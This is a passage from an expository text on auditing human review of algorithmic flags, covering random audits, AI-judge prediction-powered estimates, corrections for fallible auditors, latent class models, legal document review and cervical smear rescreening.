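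The size of the excluded pool affects recall as much as its error rate does. In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a literature review, a second reader re-examined 122 of the 591 excluded papers and found seven that belonged in the review, a far higher error rate than in the bug study. But the review had already found more than 1,500 papers, and only 469 exclusions had not been re-examined, so the estimated 21 further misses lowered recall only to 98.6%.

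Another review, *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), audited papers that a language model had rejected. It sampled 90 high-confidence rejections and put the upper limit on their miss rate at about 4%, which is the limit for a sample of that size with no misses. The model had rejected 2,343 papers. If nearly all of those rejections were high-confidence, it could have missed up to about 90 papers, compared with 580 in the provisional collection. Of 60 medium-confidence rejections, 9 needed a further look.

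### Adding a model's predictions to a random audit

If panel time is limited, an agency can try to get more information from each verdict. A statistical model or an AI system can predict how likely each of the 900 upheld flags is to be wrong. The agency adds up these probabilities, then uses the random audit to correct the total. In the running example, they add up to 60 misses across all 900 flags. For the 150 audited flags they add up to 10, but the panel found 12. The audit covered one in six flags, so the shortfall of 2 scales up to 12 for the whole pool, and the estimate is $60+6\times2=72$.

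In general, with $f_i$ for the prediction about flag $i$ and $D_i$ for the panel's verdict,

$$\widehat M=\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac{N}{m}\sum_{i\in\text{sample}}(D_i-f_i)$$

This is the doubly robust estimator from the section on the Begg–Greenes correction. It works as long as one of its two models is right. In a random audit, the agency sets the chance that a case is verified, so the verification model is right by design, and the predictions can be badly wrong without biasing the estimate.

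Angelopoulos and colleagues brought this approach into machine learning in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*. *Generation-Powered Inference for Distribution-Valued Outcomes* (2026) explains the connection by treating the unlabelled cases as missing data.

The combined estimate in the example is 72 misses, the same as from the audit alone, because the sample happened to be typical. Predictions change the estimate when the sample isn't typical. Suppose the lottery had drawn slightly too many simple claims, so that the predictions for the sample added up to 9 and the panel found 11 misses. The audit alone would give 66 misses. The combined estimate would still be $60+6\times2=72$, because the predictions correct for the sample being easier than average.

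This adds more precision when the predictions follow the truth more closely. Analysts can also give the predictions a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, replacing each $f_i$ in the formula with $w f_i$. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even when the predictions are biased, and that a suitable weight guarantees a variance no larger than that of human labels alone. The best weight multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between predictions and verdicts, so halving the width of an interval requires a correlation of about 0.87.

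Rare misses make a useful correlation hard to reach. Suppose an AI system gives a yes-or-no opinion on every upheld flag. It recognises 80% of the misses but also objects to 10% of the correctly upheld flags. That sounds like a competent assistant, but with 72 misses among 900 flags, it would raise about 83 false alarms and only 58 correct ones. The effect on the invented audit would be this:

| Method | Standard error of the number of misses | Interval for the capture rate |
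|---|---|---|
| Audit alone | 18 | 40% to 65% |
| AI opinions at full weight | 22 | 38% to 67% |
| AI opinions at the best weight (0.39) | 16 | 42% to 63% |

Giving the AI system full weight makes the estimate less precise than using the audit alone. At the best weight, the system improves precision as much as auditing about 195 flags instead of 150.

### Measured gains and failures with AI judges

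Most recent experiments with these methods have a language model rate the outputs of other AI systems and use a smaller number of human ratings to correct this AI judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the prediction-powered estimate is unbiased in this setting and splits its variance into two parts. One part shrinks as the judge rates more cases, and those ratings are easy to get. The other depends on the judge's mistakes and shrinks only as people check more cases, no matter how many the judge rates.

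*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different correction, based on the judge's measured error rates. If the judge is accurate enough, the corrected estimates can have lower variance than estimates from human ratings alone.

*Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a simulation with 200 labelled cases. The best possible predictions reduced the average interval length from 1.15 to 0.45, while a poor prediction rule increased it to 1.22.

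Gains were much smaller in *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compared real AI judges' scores with workers' ratings of occupational tasks. At full weight, judges that correlated weakly with the workers made estimates up to 1.8 times as variable as those from human ratings alone. Tuning the weight removed this harm but also nearly all the benefit, leaving estimates 0.96 to 1.02 times as variable as those from human ratings alone. An agency therefore can't assume that an AI judge will reduce the number of audits it needs until it has measured how well the judge's scores correlate with human ratings on its own cases.

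Another risk is that a model trained on the audited cases will fit them better than the rest, which makes its errors look too small. In the simulation with 200 labels, intervals from a model trained on the same labels contained the true value only 87.1% of the time. *Cross-fitting*, which divides the labelled cases into groups and predicts each group with a model trained on the others, raised this to 94.0%. With 400 labels, the intervals contained the true value 93.6% of the time even without cross-fitting.

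Prediction-powered inference can do worse than classical methods when there are very few human labels, according to earlier findings cited in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). The paper presents a software package that requires at least 15 labels. In about 3.68 million simulated trials, the package's tests kept false-alarm rates at the intended level. But 15 labels would be far too few for the benefits audit, because a random sample of 15 upheld flags would contain about one miss.

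### Predictions cannot rescue a clean audit

If the panel had found no misses among the 150 flags, the correction would have cancelled the predictions, giving a prediction-powered estimate of $60+6\times(0-10)=0$. If the sampled flags had been slightly riskier than average, with predictions adding up to 11 instead of 10, the estimate would have been minus 6. The agency would still need the exact limit of 19 misses, which doesn't use the predictions.

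When positive cases are rare, confidence intervals can contain the true rate less often than their nominal level. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, compared several methods on eight datasets, one of which contained 142,404 credit card transactions, only 223 of them fraudulent. A random sample of 2.5% of the transactions would contain about 5 or 6 frauds. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate 92.1% of the time, both for plain random sampling and for random sampling with predictions added.

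Three other methods also used the model's predictions to help choose which transactions to label, favouring those with uncertain predictions. Their intervals contained the true rate only 63% to 82% of the time. Wu and colleagues suspect that frauds the model classified as honest with high confidence made the problem worse. The model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a fraud probability below 1%, so these methods were unlikely to select them. If a sample includes none of these frauds, the estimated fraud rate and its margin of error are both too low. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) similarly warns about audits that concentrate on low-confidence outputs.

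The benefits agency could face the same problem with duplicated income records. If its prediction model makes the same mistake as the flagging algorithm, it will give those flags a high probability of being correct, and an audit that favors flags with uncertain predictions will rarely select them. If every flag had an equal chance of selection, the panel would on average find such flags in proportion to their number, although a sample of 150 could still easily miss a group of 10 or 15.

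## When the auditor can be wrong or the truth cannot be observed

The estimates so far assume that the expert panel's verdicts are correct. But experts make mistakes, and when misses are rare, even a small error rate can produce more false reports of misses than true ones.

In a new version of the invented benefits example, 9 of the 900 upheld flags are misses. The panel recognises 90% of misses but also wrongly reports 2% of correctly upheld flags. If it checked all 900, the expected results would be these:

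| | Reported as a miss | Accepted as correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 8.1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Correctly upheld | 17.8 | 873.2 | 891 |
| Total | 25.9 | 874.1 | 900 |

The panel would report about 26 misses, nearly three times the true number, because it would count about 18 correct decisions as misses. If reviewers had rightly overturned 80 other flags, their true capture rate would be 90% (80/89), but the agency would calculate 75% (80/106).

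With these error rates, the panel overestimates the number of misses when fewer than a sixth of the upheld flags are wrong and underestimates it when more than a sixth are. It would report about 300 misses for process B from the earlier comparison, which has 320.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978. Let $q$ be the share of upheld flags that the panel reports as misses, $Se_A$ and $Sp_A$ the panel's own sensitivity and specificity, and $f=1-Sp_A$ its false-report rate. The estimated true share of misses is

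$$\hat\pi=\frac{q+Sp_A-1}{Se_A+Sp_A-1}=\frac{q-f}{Se_A-f}$$

The numerator subtracts the reports that the panel would make if no flags were wrong. The denominator is the rate at which the panel reports real misses minus the rate at which it reports correct decisions as misses. In the example, $(0.0288-0.02)/(0.90-0.02)$ is 1%, or 9 of the 900 flags.

The correction makes less difference when misses are common. In the random audit that found 12 misses among 150 upheld flags, it lowers the reported 8% to 6.8%, which reduces the estimated number of misses from 72 to 61. The same panel judged the overturned flags, so the number of wrong flags among them also needs correcting, from 80 to about 89. Together, these changes raise the capture rate from 53% to 59%.

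The estimate depends heavily on the false-report rate. If that rate were 1% instead of 2%, the same 26 reports would imply 19 misses instead of 9, and at 2.9% they would imply none. The panel's sensitivity matters much less here, since lowering it from 90% to 80% raises the estimate only from 9 to 10.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) describes an HIV survey with the same weakness. Of 225 pregnant participants who took a rapid test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. A separate validation study had found the test 94.1% sensitive and 96.9% specific, and correcting for those error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. But the specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. If none had, the corrected estimate would have been 5.7%, and if two had, it would have been negative.

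The variance formula shows how much this matters:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\pi)\approx\frac{1}{(Se_A+Sp_A-1)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+\frac{Se_A(1-Se_A)\,\hat\pi^2}{m}+\frac{Sp_A(1-Sp_A)(1-\hat\pi)^2}{r}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of people in the survey, and $m$ and $r$ are the numbers with and without the condition in the validation study. In the HIV survey the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, and about 80% of the variance comes from those 32 people. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the interval Rogan and Gladen built from this formula is known to perform poorly. Edwards and colleagues mention bootstrapping the survey and the validation data together as an alternative.

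The correction fails if the panel is equally likely to report a miss whether or not there was one, because the denominator is then zero. It can also give impossible answers. If the benefits panel checked a random 150 of the 900 flags, it would report three or fewer misses about 37% of the time, and the corrected estimate would then be zero or negative even though the 900 flags include 9 misses.

Analysts usually replace negative estimates with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does for a language model that judged whether pairs of review comments were similar. But a zero produced this way doesn't show that nothing was missed. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge reported no defects in a batch where human review confirmed 23. The correction could not recover those defects at any assumed sensitivity or specificity, because there were no reports to scale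 up.

The formula also assumes that the panel is as accurate on the audited flags as it was on the cases used to test it. That is hard to guarantee if the test cases were easier or harder than the agency's usual ones.

### Testing people on cases with known answers

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly measured a human reviewer's accuracy in *From Alarms to Probabilities*. The reviewer listened to vibration recordings from a compressor production line, where four automated detectors screened 46,023 units. The researchers tested the reviewer on 25 recordings from compressors with deliberately installed faults and 25 from normal ones, without saying which were which.

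The reviewer gave a definite answer on 40 of the 50 units, correctly identifying 19 of 21 faulty units (a sensitivity of 90.5%) but only 8 of 19 normal ones (a specificity of 42.1%).

The team had chosen unusually difficult recordings, so the specificity measured on them couldn't apply to ordinary ones. A reviewer who wrongly rejected 58% of normal units would reject at least about half of any sample, but this reviewer rejected only 13.3% of a random sample of units that had raised no alarm. For units without alarms, Feng and colleagues assumed a false-report rate of 5% to 10%, which lowers the estimated share of missed faults to between 4% and 10%, or roughly 1,700 to 4,000 units across the whole line instead of 5,500. The blind test supports the sensitivity used in this calculation, but the false-report rate matters more and is largely a judgement.

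The face recognition experiment by Edakoth and colleagues also used known answers, to test reviewers themselves. Each of the 801 untrained volunteers judged 12 pairs of photographs chosen for one of four commercial algorithms, and 9 of the 12 were false matches. These are the results by how rarely the algorithm would match two different people:

| False-match rate of the setting | False matches missed | False matches detected |
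|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 91.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | about 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 79% |

(The middle row is a calculation from the paper's signal-detection statistics. The paper's discussion states that detection fell by more than half at the strictest setting, but its results show that the share *missed* more than doubled.)

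The team picked the three highest-scoring false matches in each band for each algorithm to approximate the lower limit of human performance, so these figures aren't the capture rates of a working face recognition system. Volunteers would probably do better on typical false matches from the same band.

Several other features of the study probably made detection look better than it would be in practice. Three quarters of the pairs were false matches, which may have encouraged volunteers to answer "different people", and they recognised only 67% of the true matches. The analysis also counted "I am not sure" as a rejection, whereas a doubtful official might let the match stand. All the photographs were high quality, and the volunteers didn't see the algorithm's decision.

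The overall miss rate also depends on the mix of cases. Volunteers saw equal numbers from each band and missed about 13% overall. At a threshold of 1 in 1,000, about nine tenths of false matches would fall in the easiest band, so the same miss rates within each band would average about 9%. The 801 volunteers also judged only 33 different false matches. Adding volunteers would make the estimate for those 33 pairs more precise, but it wouldn't make the pairs more representative.

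A benefits agency could hide files with known errors in its reviewers' ordinary work, which would keep the working conditions realistic. It would still need a random audit to find out which kinds of wrong flags its algorithm produces and how often.

### When the panel makes the same mistakes as the reviewer

Suppose the agency has 60 misses beyond the 72 the audit estimated. In each, the claimant sent a letter explaining the suspicious income, but the letter never reached the file. The reviewer upheld the flag because the file supported it, and the panel agrees for the same reason. The audit still gives a capture rate of 53%, but the true rate is 38% (80/212).

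The Rogan–Gladen correction could fix this only if the agency knew that the panel recognises 55% of misses (72/132). A test with complete files would have given a much higher figure. The agency needs to know how well the panel recognises the wrong flags that *reviewers missed*, which are likely the hardest.

Medical researchers have the same problem when two tests depend on the same sample. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) examines a COVID-19 antigen test that its manufacturer had compared with a PCR laboratory test. The antigen test missed 15.4% of the people with a positive PCR result. But PCR misses some infections too, and both tests may miss an infection if the swab collects too little virus.

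Obradović calculates the range of possible answers without assuming anything about how the two tests' errors are related. If PCR detects 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, the antigen test's true miss rate was between 20% and 23.9%. The upper limit applies if the antigen test missed every infection that PCR missed, so that it detected 84.6% of the 90% that PCR detected. The lower limit applies if the antigen test caught as many of the infections that PCR missed as the data allow.

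The same reasoning works for the original random audit. Suppose the panel never calls a correct flag wrong but recognises only 90% of the wrong ones. It found 80 wrong flags among those overturned and an estimated 72 among those upheld, so there are about 169 in total, and it missed 17 of them. If reviewers upheld all 17, the capture rate is 47%. If reviewers overturned all 17 and the panel wrongly counted those overturns as mistakes, the rate is 57%.

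An agency can narrow this range by assuming what Obradović calls a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when the panel fails to recognise a wrong flag, the reviewer is more likely than not to have failed too. This seems reasonable if the panel and the reviewer worked from the same file. Under this assumption, at least half of the 17 are misses, and the capture rate is at most 52%.

### Blinding and double reading

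The panel may also repeat a reviewer's mistake because the algorithm's score or explanation swayed both. The agency should therefore remove the score, the reason for the flag, and the reviewer's decision from the files. If it also audits unflagged claims, it can mix them in so that the panel can't assume every file is suspicious.

Breast cancer screening provides evidence that people follow an earlier decision when they can see it. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* used data on 1,119,191 women from 43 screening centres. When the first reader had recalled a woman for more tests, the second was more likely to recall her too if they could see that decision.

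With blinding, the odds of recall were about 8% lower, and the share of recalled women who had cancer was 22.1%, compared with 20.6% without it. There was no clear difference in how many cancers the readers found. This was a cohort study, so other differences between blinded and unblinded readings may have contributed.

Earlier research cited in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that blinded readers recalled more women, not fewer. The difference may be because a third reader settled every disagreement in the English data. When a second reader copied a recall, there was no disagreement, so the third reader had no chance to reverse it. According to the same paper, UK reporting systems let second readers unblind themselves, which suggests that an agency's software should hide earlier decisions until the panel member has entered a verdict.

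*Double reading with adjudication* would work in a similar way for upheld flags. Two panel members judge each flag without consulting each other, and a third decides if they disagree. Suppose all three have the error rates from the start of this section and make their mistakes independently. For the 900 flags with 9 misses, they would report about 10 misses instead of 26, and the third member would examine only about 37 flags.

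But the third member never sees a flag on which the first two agree, even if both are wrong. If half of the false reports came from something in the case that misleads every expert, the three would still report about 18 misses. If a letter is missing from the file, blinding and extra readers won't help, and somebody has to contact the claimant.

Feng and colleagues found that a second opinion can add almost no information when both sources make the same errors. The reviewer confirmed a problem in 20.4% of units when the impact detector raised an alarm alone, and in 21.0% when a second detector agreed. Both detectors reacted to outside knocks and corrupted recordings. Panels of AI judges can have the same weakness. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation*, cites a panel of nine that provided only about as much information as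 two independent votes.

### Latent class models

If nobody's verdict is reliable enough to count as the truth, an agency can estimate everyone's accuracy at once from the pattern of agreement. A *latent class model* assumes that each flag belongs to one of two hidden classes, right or wrong. Let $y_j$ be 1 if person $j$ calls the flag wrong and 0 otherwise, and let $\pi$ be the share of flags that are wrong. The probability of a particular set of $R$ verdicts is

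$$P(y_1,\dots,y_R)=\pi\prod_{j=1}^{R}Se_j^{\,y_j}(1-Se_j)^{1-y_j}+(1-\pi)\prod_{j=1}^{R}(1-Sp_j)^{y_j}Sp_j^{\,1-y_j}$$

A computer finds the values of $\pi$, $Se_j$ and $Sp_j$ that best fit the observed frequency of each combination of verdicts. Three people, such as the reviewer and two panel members, can produce eight combinations. Seven of the eight counts can vary freely, and the model has seven unknowns, so the data are just sufficient to estimate them.

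Multiplying the probabilities assumes *conditional independence*, meaning that once we know whether a flag is wrong, knowing one person's verdict doesn't help us predict another's. A missing letter breaks this assumption, because everyone who relies on the file makes the same mistake. All three people would call the 60 flags with missing letters right, and their agreement would count in the model as strong evidence that the flags are right.

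Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, fitted such models to simulated data sets, each with 500 people and five tests (four similar blood tests and a bacterial culture). When the blood tests tended to miss the same infected people but the model assumed that the tests' errors were independent, the 95% intervals for the culture's specificity contained the true value only 8.3% of the time. A model that allowed for the shared errors raised this to 96.9%.

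The model underestimated the specificity of the culture, the one test whose errors were independent. This was probably because, when all four blood tests missed an infection, the model tended to classify the person as healthy and count the culture's correct positive as a false one. Similarly, if four auditors read the same incomplete file and a fifth phoned the claimant, a latent class model could rate the fifth as unreliable.

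Treating the culture as perfect was still worse, because the intervals for the blood tests' specificity then never contained the true value. An agency with several fallible auditors may therefore do better by using a latent class model than by treating one auditor as infallible.

Allowing for shared errors adds unknowns, so the data may contain too little information for a unique estimate (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021, *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*). With three reviewers, even one extra term is too many. Estimates also depend on which errors the model allows to be related. When Keddie and colleagues reanalysed five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, in 320 Thai patients, the estimated sensitivity of culture ranged from 60% to 74% depending on this choice.

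*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption for language models because they share training data and methods, and it gives a range of answers instead of a single one. Sunkavalli proposes a way to measure how much a reference set shares the judges' errors, using at least two judges and two reference sets. However, both real panels failed the preliminary check on the method's assumptions, so the method remains untested outside simulations.

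### Judging overturned flags by panel and upheld flags by appeal

An agency might send only overturned flags to its panel and count an upheld flag as correct unless the claimant wins an appeal. This is differential verification, as when doctors follow up patients who test negative instead of giving them an invasive test.

In the original benefits example, where 10 appeals succeeded, the agency would count the other 890 upheld flags as right. That gives a capture rate of 89% (80/90) and a specificity of 98% (890/910). The complete-case analysis gave the same capture rate, but its specificity of 50% might have made someone suspicious. With the agency's method, both figures look excellent, although the random audit estimate of the capture rate was 53%.

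According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, medical studies also inflate both figures when they use a better reference test for positives than for negatives. But appeals aren't always the weaker check, because a tribunal that accepted new documents might find errors the panel would have overlooked.

The problem also occurs in policing. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* criticises studies of officers who judged which drugs a person had taken. In one study, laboratories tested for methaqualone and mescaline only when the officer had predicted them, so the tests could not reveal that an officer had overlooked either drug.

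Naaktgeboren and colleagues warn that filling gaps in verification with a less accurate reference standard can increase the bias. When the method of checking depends entirely on the test result, they suggest reporting the predictive values separately. The agency could report that its panel confirmed 80% of overturned flags and that successful appeals reversed 1.1% of upheld ones, without combining the two figures in a capture rate.

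### Decisions that prevent the outcome

Sometimes even a perfect panel can't establish the truth, because the decision prevents the event that would reveal it. Nobody learns whether an applicant who was refused a loan would have repaid it, or whether a defendant detained before trial would have come to court. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*.

In another invented example, an algorithm flags 1,000 loan applicants as likely to default. Reviewers overturn 100 of the flags and grant the loans, and 80 of those borrowers repay. If a flag counts as wrong when the applicant would have repaid, the capture rate could be anything from 8% (80/980) to 100%, because nobody knows how many of the 900 refused applicants would have repaid. Having the panel audit a random sample of the refusals wouldn't narrow the range, because the panel could only read the applications and make its own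 prediction.

The lender could find out by granting loans to a random sample of the 900 and waiting to see who repays. It would lose money if many defaulted, but it would observe real outcomes. A court could hardly run the same experiment by releasing defendants at random.

Differences between reviewers can provide some of the same information. Suppose the lender assigns flagged applicants to reviewers at random. For every 1,000 flags, a strict reviewer grants 100 loans, of which 80 are repaid, and a lenient one grants 300, of which 210 are repaid. Since both see similar applicants, at least about 210 of the strict reviewer's 1,000 would also have repaid. The strict reviewer's capture rate is therefore at most about 38% (80/210). It may be much lower, because nobody knows how many of the 700 applicants the lenient reviewer refused would have repaid.

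Before an audit, an organisation needs to decide whether it is looking for cases where *the rules were misapplied* or *the prediction was false*. A lender misapplies its rules if it refuses an applicant because of debts belonging to somebody with the same name. A panel can discover that error from the records, even if the applicant would have defaulted anyway. The prediction is false if the applicant would have repaid, even if the lender followed every rule.

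The two definitions can give very different capture rates. Suppose each of the 900 refused applicants had a 40% chance of defaulting, and the lender's rules required refusal at that level of risk. About 540 would have repaid. Counting those as misses gives a capture rate of 13% (80/620), even though the rules required every refusal.

An organisation also has to apply the same definition of error to both kinds of decision. If a lender judged its granted loans by repayment and its refusals by whether a panel found a broken rule, the capture rate would describe neither kind of error. To calculate a capture rate for misapplied rules, the lender would need the panel to examine the granted loans too, including those that borrowers failed to repay.

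## Existing audits of cleared and unflagged cases

Lawyers, medical laboratories, benefit agencies and researchers already re-examine some of the cases that a reviewer cleared or that software never flagged. Their audits differ in how they choose the cases and in what the second examiner knows about the first decision. Both differences affect whether the results can show how much the first reviewer missed.

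### Document review in an antitrust case

In a US lawsuit, each side can ask the other for documents relevant to the dispute. A large company may have to search millions of emails, so its lawyers often use software that learns from their decisions and predicts which documents are relevant. Reviewers read only the documents that the software selects. The other side can't easily tell what is missing from the documents it receives.

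U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018) is an order that sets out how to check for this in a case about chicken production. Once a party believes it has found substantially all of the relevant documents, it must divide the collection into groups and draw a random sample from each:

| Group | Sample if software excluded some documents | Sample if people read everything |
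|---|---|---|
| Coded relevant | 500 | 500 |
| Coded not relevant by a human reviewer | 500 | 2,500 |
| Excluded by the software and never read | 2,000 | (no such group) |

The party then has to mix the samples and remove any sign of which group a document came from or how reviewers had coded it. A lawyer who knows the case judges all 3,000 documents.

The verdicts provide an estimate of recall, the share of all relevant documents that the party found. If the three groups contain $N_1$, $N_2$ and $N_3$ documents, and the lawyer judges $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ of the sampled ones relevant, then

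$$\widehat{\text{recall}}=\frac{N_1\frac{x_1}{500}}{N_1\frac{x_1}{500}+N_2\frac{x_2}{500}+N_3\frac{x_3}{2000}}$$

The second term in the denominator estimates the number of relevant documents that reviewers rejected by mistake, and the third estimates the number that the software excluded. The formula extends the weighted estimate used for the random audit of benefit claims to a third group.

These invented numbers show how it works:

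| Group | Documents | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded relevant | 40,000 | 450 of 500 | 36,000 |
| Coded not relevant | 60,000 | 25 of 500 | 3,000 |
| Excluded by the software | 300,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 6,000 |

Recall is 36,000/45,000, or 80%, with a 95% interval of about 76% to 84%.

The groups closely match those of the benefits agency. When the software selects a document, it has in effect flagged it. A reviewer who codes the document relevant upholds the flag, and one who codes it not relevant overturns it. The excluded documents are the unflagged cases. (The match is loose if some documents reached the reviewers by another route, which the order allows.)

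Lawyers worry about losing relevant documents, whereas the capture rate measures how often reviewers catch wrong flags, which here are irrelevant documents that the software selected. The same 3,000 verdicts would be enough to estimate both the loss and the capture rate. In the example, reviewers correctly rejected 57,000 irrelevant documents and let 4,000 through, so their capture rate is 93%. The order doesn't require this calculation, but an agency that copied the design could do it without any extra review.

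The order sets the same sample sizes for any collection, although a party can object that they are too burdensome. With fixed sample sizes, the estimate is less precise when relevant documents are rare. If the software had excluded 3 million documents instead of 300,000, and only 4 of the 2,000 sampled were relevant, the estimated recall would still be 80%, but the interval would run from about 67% to 89%.

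According to the order, recall of roughly 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but doesn't prove that the review was adequate. The parties also have to consider whether the missed documents are new and important or just duplicates. The producing party must therefore hand over the verdict on every sampled document and a copy of each relevant one it missed, unless the document is legally privileged. If too many important documents remain in the rejected or excluded groups, the review continues and the party may have to repeat the audit.

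A benefits agency shouldn't adopt 70% to 80% as its standard. A missed email may add nothing to the 36,000 the other side already has, but the agency's correct decisions about other people don't help a claimant who was wrongly refused.

The lawyer who judges the audit sample may have worked on the original review, and could repeat its mistakes even without seeing the earlier coding. The lawyer's errors also matter most in the excluded group, where relevant documents are rarest. If the lawyer wrongly called 1% of irrelevant documents relevant, that alone would account for about 20 of the 40 in the example.

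Recall also covers only the documents that remained after keyword searches and other filters. If those filters had kept 75% of the company's relevant documents, recall of 80% would mean that the party found only 60% of the total. An agency has the same problem if it removes some claims before running its algorithm.

### Rescreening negative cervical smears

In a cervical screening laboratory, technicians check slides for abnormal cells and call most of the slides negative. A US federal regulation, 42 CFR 493.1274, requires a supervisor or another qualified technician to re-examine at least 10% of the negative cases before the laboratory reports the results. Federal guidance adds that the technicians doing the initial screening shouldn't know which slides will be chosen. It exempts one-person laboratories and those that employ only pathologists qualified as supervisors.

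The laboratory must choose cases at random but also include patients known to have a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. Including these patients finds more errors. In *Percentages of cervical cytologic diagnoses as a quality assurance method* (1998), a laboratory rescreened every negative smear from clinics where more than 20% of smears were abnormal, and 5% of the negatives from other clinics. It reported a false-negative fraction of 5.9%, compared with 3% when it rescreened a random 10% of all negatives.

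The laboratory had mostly checked the kinds of cases where errors were more common, so the higher figure is not evidence that the screeners had got worse. A laboratory that mixes random and targeted cases therefore has to weight its results, as in the stratified benefits audit.

The CDC, the US public health agency, states that an accurate false-negative rate requires random rescreening. It found published rates ranging from under 1% to 93%, partly because some studies reported the share of negative smears that were abnormal instead of the share of abnormal smears that screeners had called negative. In the invented benefits audit, the equivalent figures are 8% and 47%.

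The regulation also requires a laboratory that finds cancer or high-grade changes in a patient to re-examine any of her negative slides from the previous five years that it still has. Like an appeal, this review can correct an individual mistake, but it covers only women whose disease has been found.

### Second readers who miss most of the errors

A random 10% sample ought to show how much the screeners miss, but only if the second reader recognises the missed cases. Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001) tested this in *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, using results from a trial of an automated slide reader that covered 25,124 slides. Routine manual rescreening missed 73% of the errors at the lowest threshold of abnormality. It detected 11 cases, so there were about 41 in total. At the next threshold it missed every case, although there were few of them.

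This can make a laboratory look much better than it is. Suppose 1,000 smears are abnormal and screeners catch 800 of them. A random tenth of the negatives would contain about 20 of the 200 missed smears, and a second reader who recognises 27% of those would find 5.4 on average. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 54 missed smears and a sensitivity of 94%, when the true sensitivity is 80%.

Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, report that most US laboratories calculate sensitivities well above 95% from rescreening, while the figure in large blinded studies is consistently around 80%.

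If the laboratory in the example knew that its second reader recognised 27% of missed smears, it could divide 54 by 0.27 to get the correct total of 200. But it can't learn that percentage by rescreening only negatives, because none of those slides are known to be abnormal. The reader also knows that a colleague has already called every slide negative, and so expects to find almost nothing.

### Reading the slides quickly beforehand

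Renshaw and colleagues recommend doing the quick check before the full screening. In their laboratory in Montreal, one technician looked at every routine slide for 45 to 90 seconds and recorded whether it needed review. A different technician then screened the slide in full without knowing that result. If either technician thought the slide was abnormal, a pathologist made the final diagnosis.

The abnormal slides that the first technician picked out become a test for the second. Suppose the quick look identified 400 abnormal slides, and the full screening found 340 of those 400 plus 510 others:

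| Abnormal slides | Picked out in the quick look | Not picked out |
|---|---|---|
| Found by full screening | 340 | 510 |
| Missed by full screening | 60 | unknown |

Full screening found 340 of the 400 abnormal slides that the quick look found, or 85%. If it did equally well on the abnormal slides that the quick look missed, the 850 it found overall would be 85% of all abnormal slides. The total would then be 1,000, and both technicians would have missed 90. Without this correction, the laboratory would have calculated a sensitivity of 93% for full screening, because it found 850 of the 910 abnormal slides that at least one technician found.

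Renshaw and colleagues did the equivalent calculation by dividing the uncorrected miss rate by the sensitivity of the quick look. They estimated the sensitivity of full screening for 51,792 smears over 16 months, and found 85% in the first half and 88% in the second. Individual technicians' sensitivity ranged from 64% to 100%.

An agency could try this by having a second official glance at every flagged claim before the reviewer decides. But like the simplest latent class model, this method assumes the two people's errors are unrelated. If they made the same mistakes, the estimated capture rate would be too high.

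In the Montreal data, the share of slides that a technician called abnormal, which is easy to collect and resembles a reviewer's override rate, had a correlation of 0.83 with sensitivity in the first period and 0.28 in the second. Among 11 technicians chosen so that their combined sensitivity was 95%, the correlation was about zero. Renshaw and colleagues suggest that this share tracks sensitivity best when a laboratory performs poorly, because mistakes then have a larger effect on it. The correlations are rough because each group had only 11 to 15 technicians, but they give an agency little reason to expect that override rates will distinguish good reviewers from very good ones.

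### Fast checks of every negative in Britain

British laboratories gave every negative or inadequate slide a second look of about 60 seconds instead of fully rescreening 10% of negatives, according to *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme. This quick check was recommended after evidence that it was as good as the 10% rescreen at preventing false negatives.

*Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing*, a meta-analysis of 14 studies by Arbyn and Schenck, found that a rapid second look detected an extra abnormality in 0.18% of the slides reviewed and a high-grade one in 0.02%. These figures count only the errors that the second look found, so they are little help in estimating how many it missed.

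At least two Welsh laboratories mixed known abnormal slides into those awaiting a second reading. This measures how often the second reader recognises an abnormality, which is unknown under the US rescreening rule. As with any test on known cases, the added slides need to be as difficult as the ones that screeners miss in practice.

*Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, a Polish audit, concerns women who had a negative smear and were later diagnosed with invasive cervical cancer. Experts who knew about the cancer might search the old slide harder than anyone would in routine screening. To keep the experts from knowing which slides were under suspicion, the researchers mixed the 613 suspected false negatives with 1,226 randomly selected slides.

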